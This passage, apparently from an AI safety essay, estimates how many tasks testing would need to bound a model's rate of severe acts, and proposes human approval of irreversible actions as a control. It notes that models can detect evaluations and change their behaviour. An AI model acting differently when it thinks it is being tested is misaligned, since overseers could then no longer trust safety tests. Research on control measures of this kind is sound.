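No current test can measure such a low rate directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that s is below one in 3.7 trillion, testers would need about 11 trillion randomly chosen tasks without a severe act, equal to 30 years of the assistant's normal use. As with the prescriptions, they would need far fewer if they tested where they expect trouble, but nobody can safely give a model control of a country as a test. A staged test gives weaker evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models can now detect some evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

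Employers are just as unsure about their staff, so many firms require two signatures on a large payment. If a person had to approve every irreversible act and caught 99 out of 100 severe ones, the assistant could attempt severe acts 100 times as often without more of them getting through. A random test would then take less than four months of normal use instead of 30 years. However, the approver would have to stay alert, and the assistant would have to recognise which acts are irreversible. Cohen and colleagues' proposed imitator, which asks for help, would have a proved limit but isn't yet practical to build.
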